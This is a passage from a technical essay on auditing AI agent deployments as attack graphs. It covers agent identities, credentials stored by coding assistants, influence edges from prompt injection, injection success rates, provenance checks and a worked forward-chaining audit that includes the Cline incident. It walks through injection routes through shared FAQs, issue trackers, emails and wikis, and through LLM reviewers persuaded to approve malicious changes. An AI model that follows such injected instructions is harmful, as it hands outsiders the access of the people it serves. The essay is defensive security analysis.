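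Some permissions don't appear on the agent identity. A blueprint can specify permissions for its agents to inherit, and they take effect once an administrator also grants them to the blueprint principal. A graph needs a composite edge to represent these two conditions. Compass Security found that a blueprint principal can always create new agent identities, which then inherit those permissions. A blueprint with no agents can therefore still be dangerous, like the AWS user who can create an administrator role that doesn't exist yet.

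The agents may also be in another organization's tenant. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated an attack using a blueprint that had no agents in a company's main tenant but controlled one in a subsidiary's tenant. That agent had enough permissions to take over the subsidiary's tenant. A snapshot of the main tenant alone would show no path to the subsidiary's tenant. In a later post, Datadog Security Labs advises companies to restrict the roles that can take over blueprints and to review agents made from other organizations' blueprints.

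Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* found that the Agent ID Administrator role could also take over accounts unrelated to agents. According to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft fixed it across its cloud by April 9. The role can no longer manage ownership of those accounts, but it still controls blueprints because its purpose is to manage agents.

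### What the extension leaves out

SpecterOps' extension draws an AZAgent_ActsAs edge only after confirming that an agent uses credentials other than the invoking user's. If the collector can't determine the setting, the graph omits this edge, even though the agent may be acting as its maker.

The extension omits connection sharing, permission to run certain flows, and the edge from a stored connection to the identity it signs in as. In the payroll example, a search could follow Helper through both flows and then stop at the stored connection. Someone would have to look up that the connection signs in as Backup.

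The extension covers even less of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents. It includes Foundry projects and roles assigned across a whole account. In July 2026, support was still under development for roles limited to one project and for Foundry's agents, their identities and their links to other agents. Shamir's list of supported relations also doesn't mention Connected Agents or inherited permissions, so an auditor should check those separately.

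### Tokens on a developer's laptop

Many agents, especially coding assistants, run on employees' own computers, and they need credentials too. The security company Netwrix examined 14 such tools in *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) and found that many store credentials as readable text in predictable places. Others use the operating system's protected store, and the same tool may use different methods on Linux and on a Mac.

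These files create session edges in a new place. If Dana's coding assistant has saved a token for GitHub, whoever controls her laptop may be able to act as her there:

Dana's laptop → stored token → Dana (GitHub)

Unlike a Windows session edge, this edge may not require administrative access, because any program running as Dana can read her files. If the file's permissions let every local user read it, a program running under another person's account on the laptop can read it too. The token can also remain in the file after Dana logs out. An access token may soon expire, but some tools store a refresh token beside it, which an attacker can use to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

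A single configuration file may produce several edges. Assistants often connect to outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and one file can hold the tokens for all of these servers. Netwrix gives an example with credentials for GitHub, Azure DevOps, Slack and a database. Conversation logs can also contain credentials, and Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that two coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, saved logs that every user of the computer could read.

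Netwrix's free scanner, AIHound, looks for these credentials and exports its findings to BloodHound through OpenGraph. Netwrix's *AIHound* lists scanners for 29 AI tools and a query that follows this chain:

AI tool → MCP server → credential → service

AIHound rates a readable secret as critical if every local user can open the file and high if only its owner can. The ratings measure how easy a secret is to steal, so a "high" token for the production database may matter more than a "critical" one for a test account. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), a SpecterOps study of files that local agents leave behind, points out that a stolen credential's value depends on whether it is still valid and what it permits.

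Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* explains that AIHound's results appear alongside a company's Active Directory objects, but it doesn't describe an edge joining the two. Without one, a search that starts with Omar and reaches Dana's laptop will stop there, even if the database also contains the token saved on that laptop. The missing edge would run from the laptop to the token, and the auditor would also have to match the token to the right account. ProfileHound, another add-on that SpecterOps lists, records which computers hold a user's profile, where such secrets may be.

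## Untrusted content and shared files as routes of control

Ravi can affect Helper by asking it questions, and Mei can affect it by editing it. Someone who can do neither may still be able to affect Helper by writing something it reads.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the material it is working on, such as an email, together as text. It has to distinguish the parts it should follow from those it should treat only as information. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions where the model will read them, hoping it will follow them. Researchers call the attack indirect when the instructions are in a web page, file or email that the agent retrieves while working for somebody else.

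Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular software project. An attacker has added a sentence to the project's description telling AI systems to download and run a certain program. If the assistant does so, the program runs with the assistant's access. The attacker needs no account on the user's computer and may never have used the assistant.

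Suppose Helper looks up answers in a shared FAQ that every employee can edit. Omar isn't allowed to use Helper, but he can edit the FAQ:

Omar → FAQ → Helper

Omar has permission to write the FAQ and Helper has permission to read it, so an influence edge runs from Omar to Helper. An influence edge runs to an agent from anyone who can write content that the agent reads. What Omar gains depends on Helper's tools. If Helper can change files as Dana, a sentence Omar adds to the FAQ might cause Helper to change one of those files. This resembles a write-then-execute edge, except that Helper's model may not act on what Omar wrote, whereas Backup runs every line of Dana's script.

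### Why access reviews miss these edges

An access review of Dana's company would find that Omar can edit the FAQ, that sales staff can use Helper, and that Dana can change the payroll files. Each finding is correct and looks reasonable. The reviewer would probably rate Omar's permission as harmless, because the FAQ contains nothing secret and a mistake in it is easy to fix.

That rating assumes that only people read the FAQ. Once an agent reads it, permission to edit it may give someone as much access as the agent has. That access can also grow without anyone changing the FAQ's permissions, for example when Dana gives Helper a new tool.

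Letting an agent read a new source adds an influence edge to the agent from everyone who can write there. Read permissions therefore need review for this risk as well as for the usual concern that an agent with more to read could leak more. If Dana lets Helper read the support mailbox, anyone who knows the address gains an influence edge to Helper. The threat model in *When Child Inherits* (2026) requires only that an attacker can place content in a channel that an agent reads.

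Bishop and Snyder's *de facto* transfers already covered the case where one user writes to a mailbox and another reads it. In their model, only information passed from the writer to the reader. An agent reading the mailbox may act on that information, so control can pass as well.

Agents that share a knowledge store can pass instructions around in a loop. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base in which an agent affected by one bad entry keeps writing more bad entries for the others to read. If 12 agents can all read and write the same store, each can influence the other 11, which makes 132 edges. Drawing the store as a node reduces this to 24 edges, one in each direction for each agent, without changing which agents can reach each other.

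### Parisel's influence graph

A graph that includes every such edge may connect most of a company's agents to one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, published in July, proposes a way to keep only the edges that matter most. The nodes are agents, and an edge from agent U to agent V has to meet two conditions:

1. **A meeting.** Either U can write a resource that V can read, or the two have a direct communication channel. Parisel treats a channel as working in both directions, because an agent that only hands out tasks still reads the replies.
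2. **Enough influence potential.** A score for the pair must be at or above a threshold, θ, that the company chooses.

The score depends on how far apart resources are in the company's structure. Parisel arranges them in a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, then teams and finally the resources themselves. The lowest common ancestor of two resources is the smallest unit that contains both. If it is D levels below the root, the distance between the resources is

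distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

F is a sensitivity weight that ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. The formula uses the higher of the two resources' weights.

Take two resources in different divisions, so that their lowest common ancestor is the root. D is 0, and the distance before weighting is 2^−1, or 1/2. For two resources in the same division but different teams, D is 1, and the distance is 2^−3, or 1/8. The last column of the table uses 1.75, the weight of most of the sensitive resources in Parisel's example:

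| Lowest common ancestor | D | Distance before weighting | Distance with F = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| One level down | 1 | 1/8 | 0.219 |
| Two levels down | 2 | 1/32 | 0.055 |
| Three levels down | 3 | 1/128 | 0.014 |

Each level divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it, so two very sensitive resources in the same division (2 × 1/8 = 1/4) are still closer than two ordinary ones in different divisions.

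When agents U and V interact through a shared resource, the influence potential from U to V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The shared resource contributes nothing, since its distance from itself is zero. When the agents have a direct channel, the calculation uses everything either agent can do.

In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. An approving agent reads the report, the queue and a deployment policy, then decides whether to release something the requester wants. The report belongs to Finance and the policy to Engineering, which are both part of Operations, one level below the root. The potential from requester to approver is therefore 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. Parisel set the threshold at exactly that value, so the graph includes the edge. The approver also writes its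 decisions to a queue that the requester reads, but the resources involved all belong to one team in Finance. The potential in that direction is only about 0.014, so the graph has no edge back.

Parisel then searches this graph much as BloodHound searches its own. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach. The search also looks for suspicious combinations. It flags this pair because the requester can influence the agent that decides on its request.

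Parisel treats an edge between U and V as a sign that the configuration deserves review, not as proof that U can command V or that any data has passed between them. The edges along a path may depend on different shared resources, so one piece of text doesn't necessarily travel the whole path. The model leaves out time and conditional approvals, and it treats a filtered, authenticated channel like an open one. It also puts reading a resource and deleting it at the same point in the tree, with zero distance between them.

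### What a threshold can hide

The threshold is also a problem because the largest distance may be unrelated to what the agents share. Suppose an administrator stops the approving agent from reading the deployment policy. The potential from the requester falls to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, so the edge and the warning disappear, even though the requester still writes the evidence the approver bases its decision on.

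For a shared resource, the score is also based on what the second agent can read, not what it can write. Suppose an agent called Intake can write only to a ticket queue, and another called Payer can read only that queue but can change the payroll. The potential from Intake to Payer is zero, so any threshold above zero removes the edge, even though a misleading ticket might lead Payer to change someone's salary. Parisel's theory also limits how far apart one agent's actions may be. That limit could flag Payer separately, but the report wouldn't connect the danger to whoever writes the tickets.

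An auditor could keep the formula and measure the distance from the shared resource to everything the reading agent can change. The graph would also need nodes for employees, customers and strangers, because all of Parisel's nodes are agents and many injected instructions come from people outside the company.

The cautious alternative is to draw every influence edge. This assumes that a model will follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which Dehghantanha argues operators must expect. It is Miller and Shapiro's arrangement-only assumption applied to a language model, and it has the same advantage. If the complete graph has no path from the support mailbox to the payroll, that result doesn't depend on the model's good judgment.

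It also has the same drawback as drawing an edge from every visitor to Karp's web server. Any agent that reads the open web gets an edge from everyone who can publish a page. A company with several such agents may find that strangers can reach almost everything. That may be true in the worst case, but it doesn't help the security team decide where to begin.

### Weighting edges by measured success

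Guo and colleagues gave each edge in an Active Directory graph a failure rate, and an auditor could do the same for influence edges, using the results of injection tests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured success separately for different routes into a system of six agents:

| Route | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text in a response from an outside service | 44% |
| Messages from one agent to another | 31% |
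| Cascading attacks through the agent that directs the others | 28% |

Ranking attacks by these rates would put the cascading attacks last, although the study found that they did the most damage when they worked, because they turned control of one agent into a failure of the whole system. A weight for success therefore has to be combined with some measure of what the attacker would reach.

The rates also apply to only one system at one time, and models have been improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation included, but also that it is more prone than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A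 company that switched models would have to change the weights throughout its graph, even if no permissions had changed.

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the channel as well as the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Influence edges mostly represent attacks through tools and outside content, so a rate measured in a chat window would understate their risk.

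Test results also depend on how hard the attackers try. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported that adaptive attacks succeeded 32% of the time on a benchmark where agents use tools and 67% of the time on one where agents use a website.

### One percent, a hundred times

Suppose a test finds that an injection works 1% of the time. An auditor might be tempted to ignore the edge. But if an attacker can make 100 attempts, and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one works is

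1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make the same argument without the arithmetic in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable when a failure produces poor text, but not when it produces an irreversible action, because the attacker can try again.

The figure of 63% depends on the attempts being independent, and they may not be. The same 1% average could come from very different situations:

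| Where the 1% comes from | Chance of success after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| One agent in 100 always obeys the message and the others never do, and the attacker keeps sending it to one agent chosen at random | 1% |
| Every attempt has its own independent 1% chance | 63% |
| Exactly one of the attacker's 100 different messages works, and the attacker tries them all | 100% |

Real attempts can be far from independent, as shown by tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026 and VentureBeat reported on. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and been almost exactly 100% by the 200th.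 Attempts evidently succeeded early in some situations and kept failing in others.

Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. An auditor would badly understate the risk by using the single-attempt rate as the edge's weight, and would overstate it by assuming that attempts are independent.

In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. This is good evidence that the environment matters, but it doesn't justify deleting an edge from the graph. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, all 200 would still fail about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

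How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the company. Someone who emails an agent 100 times may attract attention, but someone who plants a sentence in the FAQ gets another attempt whenever an employee's question leads Helper to that page. Those attempts are probably not independent, because the model and the text stay the same even though the questions differ.

Multiplying rates along a path has the same weakness. If text from an outside service gets past one agent 44% of the time, and messages between agents succeed in fooling the recipient 31% of the time, multiplying gives about 14% for a path that needs both. But if both agents run the same model, a message that fools one may be more likely than average to fool the other.

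Success rates and distances are therefore more useful for choosing which influence edges to review first than for deciding which ones exist. An auditor can include every influence edge in the graph, label it as one, and exclude these edges from some searches, as with MSSQLHound's "possible" edges. The paths that disappear when they are excluded are those that depend on a model following instructions it should have ignored.

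### Checking authority and origin together

A company can make some of these paths safe without relying on the model. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two graphs and checking both whenever an agent tries to use a tool. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go.

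Suppose Ravi asks Helper to summarize the week's emails from suppliers and send him the result. One email contains instructions to send the company's price list to an outside address, and Helper's model tries to do so. Ravi is allowed to send the price list to customers, and Helper can send email for him:

**Delegation:** Ravi → Helper → email tool

**Provenance:** supplier's email → Helper → recipient's address

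The message would pass a check against the delegation graph alone. But the provenance graph shows that the address came from a supplier's email, so a rule against taking recipients from outside content would block it. If Ravi had typed the address himself, the request would pass both checks.

The supplier mailbox appears in the delegation graph as something Helper has permission to read, and in the provenance graph as a source of text that nobody at the company wrote. Permission to read an email doesn't include permission to follow the instructions in it, but an ordinary access check can't distinguish the two.

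Surapani and colleagues derive three requirements from this. Everything that enters the model's context needs a label for its source. An agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorization before it writes anything. The system must also track which later values that content influenced, so it can apply stricter rules to them. A program outside the model has to make the decision, because a model that has accepted a false instruction may also accept a false reason for it.

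Tracking influence through a language model is difficult. Once Helper has read a supplier's email, that email could affect every word it writes afterwards. A strict system would treat all of Helper's later output as untrusted and block much of its legitimate work. A looser system has to judge which parts the email affected, and it can be wrong.

CaMeL, one system that Surapani and colleagues describe, avoids some of this by working out the steps from the user's request alone. Content that the agent reads later can't change those steps, even if it persuades the model. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) instead looks for signs of an attack. It builds a graph of the agent's reasoning from a full record of its work, including any injected text, and compares it with a clean version generated separately. Differences between the two suggest an injection. Injected text may also mislead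 the program that builds the first graph, but the design allows for this because the resulting mistakes help to reveal the attack.

An auditor working from a snapshot can't consult the provenance graph of a future tool call, but the snapshot can record which tools have a provenance check and what rules each check applies. The auditor can then treat the route from the FAQ to one of Helper's tools as a composite edge, which requires that Omar can write the FAQ, that Helper reads it, and that no outside check stops the FAQ's text from determining what the tool does. If the company checks Helper's emails but not its changes to files, Omar loses his route through the email tool but can still reach Dana's files.

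## A worked audit of a small agent deployment

A tool can derive most composite edges before the search, but some conditions depend on what the intruder already controls. In the GitHub example, an intruder who controlled both Dana's account and an approver's could deploy code to production. Neither account is enough alone, so the edge can't start from a single node. An auditor can write such cases as rules and have a computer work out what follows from them.

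### Rules that need several facts

A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion:

controls Dana AND controls the approver → controls production

A method called forward chaining starts with what the intruder controls, adds whatever the rules allow, and repeats:

```
controlled = {starting point}
repeat
    new = items the rules add, given controlled and the recorded facts
    new = new minus controlled
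    controlled = controlled plus new
until new is empty
```

Suppose the intruder starts with Omar's account, and Omar can reset the passwords of both Dana and the approver. The first round adds those two accounts, the second adds production, and the third adds nothing, so the program stops. If Omar could reset only Dana's password, the program would stop after adding Dana's account. The final set is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rules again leaves it unchanged.

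The program always reaches a fixed point, because every round except the last adds at least one item and the list of items is finite. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, as long as gaining one item never makes the intruder lose another. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) calls this assumption monotonicity. With 30 items, it lets the program add at most 30 items instead of searching the more than a billion combinations an intruder could control. The assumption fails for the AWS attackers in Shevrin and Margalit's model who must give up one permission to gain another, so forward chaining could give the wrong answer for them.

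### MulVAL and ATAG

The program MulVAL applies rules of this kind to networks of machines. Scanners supply facts, such as which programs have known flaws, and 24 rules describe how an attack can proceed. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a remotely exploitable flaw, the program is listening on the network, and the attacker can connect to it. That connection may become possible only after the attacker has taken over another machine. MulVAL's write-then-execute rule gives a user's access to anyone who can change that user's files.

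MulVAL first derives everything an attacker could access, then compares the result with a policy listing the access the organization intends to allow. Ou and colleagues measured a running time of 15.8 seconds on a synthetic network of 2,000 machines.

*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) added rules for software builds, which MulVAL didn't cover. If an intruder controls the machine that builds a program, the rules treat the program as malicious and any machine that runs it as compromised. The largest test, with 100 million facts, took nearly five hours.

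*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, June 2025) extends MulVAL to applications made of several AI agents. Its facts record which agents take user input, which agents pass data to one another, which tools they have and which language model each one uses. Under a typical rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a relevant recorded weakness, and nothing filters the input.

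Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on two small applications, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

- **A trip planner with three agents.** A malicious instruction in the user's request sent the research agent to a website with hidden text. The finished itinerary then directed the traveler to a place the attacker had chosen.
- **An email responder with five agents.** The attacker's first email caused the application to reveal its own instructions in a reply. A second email caused it to search the victim's mailbox and send back details of confidential messages.

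ATAG produced a graph of each attack, so its rules can describe these attacks. But Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules with them in mind. The tests don't show whether ATAG would find an attack that nobody had described beforehand, or how many false paths it would draw.

ATAG's dependence on recorded weaknesses also makes it hard to trust a result that shows no attack path. Its database had 44 records for 37 model versions, so at least 30 versions had only one record each. The trip-planner path requires three records, so an application that ran entirely on one of those 30 versions would show no such path even if the attack worked. ATAG's facts also leave out the identity whose credentials a tool uses, so the graph has no acts-as edges. Gandhi and colleagues left larger systems and automatic repairs for future work.

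Writing more rules doesn't necessarily solve this. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, used language models to write MulVAL rules for web security and tested them on 54 hacking puzzles. The rules produced at least one path to the goal in every puzzle. In 24 of them, though, no path included any of the flaws that a player needed to exploit, and on average 83.9% of the paths were irrelevant to the solution. Some of those paths might still have worked, but finding a path to the goal was poor evidence that the rules were right.

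### The invented deployment

The following company and its agents are invented. Anyone can post a problem on the company's public issue tracker. A triage agent reads the posts and records common problems in a shared wiki. A coding agent consults the wiki and edits a build script, which a program called the build runner executes. The runner holds a key to the production system.

The auditor uses five rules. Here, controlling a resource means being able to put chosen content in it, and controlling an agent or program means being able to make it do anything its permissions allow.

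- **Write:** whoever controls a principal controls the resources it can write.
- **Read:** whoever controls a resource controls the agents that read it.
- **Run:** whoever controls a script controls the program that executes it.
- **Hold:** whoever controls a program controls the keys it holds.
- **Open:** whoever controls a key controls the system it opens.

The Read rule turns every influence edge into control. It is deliberately pessimistic, since a document that an agent retrieves may, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) puts it, "influence decisions without granting authority". The other rules describe ordinary software. Starting from an outsider with no account at the company, forward chaining adds one item per round:

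| Round | Item | Rule | Recorded fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracker | Write | Anyone can post an issue |
| 2 | Triage agent | Read | It reads new issues |
| 3 | Wiki | Write | The triage agent can edit it |
| 4 | Coding agent | Read | It consults the wiki |
| 5 | Build script | Write | The coding agent can edit it |
| 6 | Build runner | Run | It executes the script |
| 7 | Key | Hold | The runner stores it |
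| 8 | Production | Open | The key gives access to it |

A ninth round adds nothing. The outsider has permission to write to only one of these eight items, the tracker.

In February 2026, a similar route led to a real incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against an AI agent that sorted Cline's public issues, then used a shared build cache to obtain publishing credentials. Someone used one of those credentials to release an unauthorized version of Cline's software, which installed another program on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline described the added program as harmless and found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data.

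### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the company stops the coding agent from editing the build script. The agent can now only write a change request, and a trusted employee, Priya, must approve the request before the script changes. The auditor replaces the coding agent's permission to write the script with a rule that has two conditions:

controls the request AND controls its reviewer → controls the script

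The derivation now stops at five items:

tracker, triage agent, wiki, coding agent, request

The outsider can influence the request's contents but doesn't control Priya, so the new rule never applies. Priya reads the request too, but the auditor's Read rule covers only agents.

To save time, the company then replaces Priya with a language model that reads each request and approves or rejects it. The Read rule covers this reviewer, so the derivation continues to ten items:

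tracker, triage agent, wiki, coding agent, request, reviewer, script, runner, key, production

The outsider can use one request both to submit the malicious change and to persuade the reviewer to accept it, even though the approval rule seems to require two separate participants. The outsider reaches two more items than in the original deployment, the request and the reviewer, but that doesn't make production more exposed than it was before the company introduced reviews.

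Priya and the model have the same permissions to read and approve the request. Under a strict arrangement-only bound, Priya might approve anything, so the count would be ten items in both cases. The difference between five and ten comes entirely from the auditor's judgment about how Priya behaves.

This makes the five-item result a partially behavioral bound. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, gives the relation between the two kinds of bound:

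actual authority ⊆ partially behavioral bound ⊆ arrangement-only bound

Here ⊆ means "lies within", so the ten-item result is only a "maybe". The five-item result is a firm "no" as long as Priya behaves as the auditor assumed. If she approves a malicious request, the outsider's actual authority extends beyond those five items.

### When to trust a reviewer

Miller's "reliance set" consists of the participants whose behavior an analyst takes into account. Good intentions alone don't justify including a reviewer in that set, because the outsider helps write what the reviewer reads. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) describes tests in which misleading text accompanying a change led AI code reviewers to accept known security flaws. A person who reads only the description of a change can be misled in a similar way. The auditor should therefore rely on Priya only if she examines the change to the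 script itself and the runner executes exactly the version she approved.

A simple program can be easier to trust than either reviewer. If it rejects every request that touches the part of the script that uses the key, no wording in the request can change its decision. The auditor can read the program's code, as with the Caretaker, and check that the rest of the script can't reach the key another way. The program can't judge whether a permitted change is sensible, but the auditor doesn't need it to.

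The intruder must also have no other way to control the reviewer. Miller points out that anyone who relies on a program also relies on the machine that runs it. Relying on Priya likewise means relying on her laptop, her account and everyone who can reset her password. Suppose Omar at the help desk can reset it. An intruder with Omar's account could post to the public tracker like anyone else and also take over Priya's account. Both conditions of the approval rule would then hold, and the derivation would continue to production. Forward chaining finds this route if the auditor includes the facts about password resets.

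Administrators made a similar decision about trust when Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on a real network with 700 users. MulVAL found four flaws on the workstations, one of which a remote attacker could exploit. The administrators fixed that one but left the other three, because exploiting them required an account on the machine and only trusted users had accounts. Fixing them would also have meant restarting machines that people were using. The decision relied on all those users keeping their accounts safe, since an intruder with one stolen password might have been able to exploit the remaining flaws.

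MulVAL can test such assumptions by adding hypothetical flaws and running the rules again. On a synthetic network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, it took 273 seconds to check what would happen if any two kinds had an undiscovered flaw. An auditor can test reviewers the same way by running the derivation once with Priya as reliable and once with her under the intruder's control. In this deployment, the intruder reaches production in the second run, so Priya is the only barrier between the request and production.

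### Three repairs

With only one route to production, cutting any of its edges looks equally good. Real deployments usually have several, so suppose that employees can also edit the wiki, and that the coding agent reads a manual written by an outside supplier. The original deployment then has three routes:

outsider → tracker → triage agent → wiki → coding agent → script → runner → key → production

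employee → wiki → coding agent → script → runner → key → production

supplier → manual → coding agent → script → runner → key → production

The auditor can test each repair by changing the facts and running the rules again:

| Repair | Items the outsider can still reach | Routes to production it removes | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the triage agent from writing to the wiki | 2 | The outsider's | Automatic notes on common problems |
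| Require Priya's approval for script changes | 5 | All three, if she is reliable | Immediate changes to the build |
| Move the key to a separate deployment service | 8 | None, if the service installs whatever the runner builds | Deployment by the runner itself |

Cutting off the wiki leaves the outsider with only the tracker and the triage agent, even if every model follows every malicious instruction. It does nothing about employees or the supplier. The company can keep most of the benefit of the notes by having the triage agent write them somewhere that people can read but the coding agent can't.

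**Requiring approval** protects against all three starting points because their routes all pass through the script. Priya has to spend time on every change the coding agent proposes. If she gets so many requests that she starts approving them unread, the auditor can no longer rely on her review, and all three routes are open again.

**Moving the key.** After this repair, the runner no longer holds anything that opens production, but it still builds the program that the new service installs there. An intruder who controls the runner can alter that program, and production will run it. The original list could omit the program because the outsider could already reach production with the key. Now the auditor has to add it, along with a rule like the one that Soeiro and colleagues use for software builds. The outsider again reaches eight items, with the program in place of the key.

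Moving the key still helps, because an intruder can't copy it and use it later for something else. But to close the route, the deployment service would also need to check the program independently, for example by rebuilding it from a script that Priya had approved.

Cline's repairs after its incident have a similar limit. The Hacker News reports that Cline revoked the stolen token and updated its publishing system to support OIDC. The temporary credentials used with OIDC leave less for an intruder to steal, but anyone who controls a job allowed to request them can still publish.

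In the invented company, the first two repairs work well together. The outsider can't reach production even if Priya makes a mistake, and an employee or supplier who misleads the coding agent still needs her approval.

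## Authority that agents acquire while running

The audit of the invented company used a fixed list of agents and permissions, but many agents can change such a list while running. An agent may start another agent, sign in to a new service or ask someone to approve an action. Each of these can add edges that weren't in the snapshot, so the safety question arises again, this time with agents making the changes.

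| Event | What appears in the graph | Could configuration have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a subagent | A node for the subagent, an acts-as edge to the identity it uses, and influence edges between it and its parent | Yes, if the configuration fixes which subagents and identities are possible |
| Receiving a token | An acts-as edge to the token's identity | Only if the token comes from a known service or store |
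| Connecting a tool server | Nodes for its tools, edges to what they can reach, and an influence edge from whoever runs the server | Only if the agent is limited to a list of servers, and even then the tools may change |
| Gaining an approval | An edge from the agent to the approved action | It shows which actions need approval, but not what people will approve |
| Writing to persistent memory | A path from the text's author, through the memory, to later runs of the agent | It shows who can write and read the memory, but not what they will write |

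A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a subagent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the system it runs on but not the user. The service that receives the credential then can't limit the subagent to what that user may do, and a subagent that only has to summarize a document might be able to change it.

Tokens and memories can outlast the task that produced them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that a stored credential may keep working long after the user meant to withdraw access. Text that an attacker gets into an agent's memory can also affect the agent after the attacker's session has ended.

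An approval can also last longer than intended. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines coding agents that save a user's answer as a permanent rule. For example, if a command needs access outside its sandbox (the restricted area where it normally runs), the user may be able to choose "always allow and save". The saved rule covers the command's root and the paths and network access it requested, so it can apply to more than the command the user approved.

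### Recomputing the graph

One response is to rebuild the graph more often. A nightly snapshot will miss a subagent that runs for ten minutes in the afternoon, just as it can miss a short login session. The program that runs the agents could instead update the graph whenever it starts a subagent, connects a server or records an approval.

This works only for changes that the program can detect and classify as important. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on a user's computer. One update let the agent choose which shell, or command interpreter, would run a command. The update looked harmless because every old request still worked, but a company's rules about which commands were safe might have assumed a particular shell.

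In 604 releases of 39 public MCP tool servers, Ameur and colleagues found 580 changes to tools that left every old request valid, and 412 of these also let the agent supply something new. At least 76 added or widened an argument that could affect what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. The changes were concentrated in a few servers, so these counts can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP servers in general.

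None of the eight clients and scanners they surveyed was known to ask for approval again after such a change, though they couldn't settle the question for two. Asking only when old requests stop working would have produced 617 approval prompts and missed all 412 changes. Their own rule, asking whenever a tool might accept something new, would have produced 645 prompts. Asking about every change to a tool's arguments would have produced 1,197.

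No such rule detects a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to 16 tool servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, seven tools consistently responded differently than they had at first, although every server still reported the same version. A different response doesn't necessarily mean more authority, but when it does, recomputing the graph from version numbers would miss the change.

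Public registries of tool servers don't solve this either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study of 19,099 servers in which only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten during 88.6 days, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) warns, however, that an auditor who uses past changes to choose which servers to recheck will leave too many others unchecked.

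### Adding every edge that could appear

An auditor can instead add in advance every edge that the agents' rules could create. The resulting graph is larger than the actual graph at any one moment, but it stays valid during the run as long as the list of rules is complete.

Subagents needn't enlarge it much. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) limits an agent at the end of a chain of delegations to the permissions that every step passes on:

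last agent's permissions ⊆ step 1 ∩ step 2 ∩ … ∩ step *k*

If Helper can read and change files but passes on only permission to read, neither its subagent nor any agent that the subagent starts can change them. The auditor then doesn't need a node for every possible subagent, because none of them can do anything directly that Helper couldn't. But something has to enforce the limit, and according to *Bounded Agents* (2026), ordinary role-based permissions don't prevent subagents from exceeding the permissions their parents passed on.

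*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes another limit, under which an agent can hold a permission only if that permission traces back through an unbroken chain of delegation to a person who holds it.

Tool servers are harder to limit. If Helper can connect to any server on the internet, the auditor has to assume that it might connect to one run by an attacker, which might offer any tool. If the company approves ten servers, the auditor can include all their tools in the graph. But most tasks may use only one or two of them, so the graph will contain many paths that no actual run could follow.

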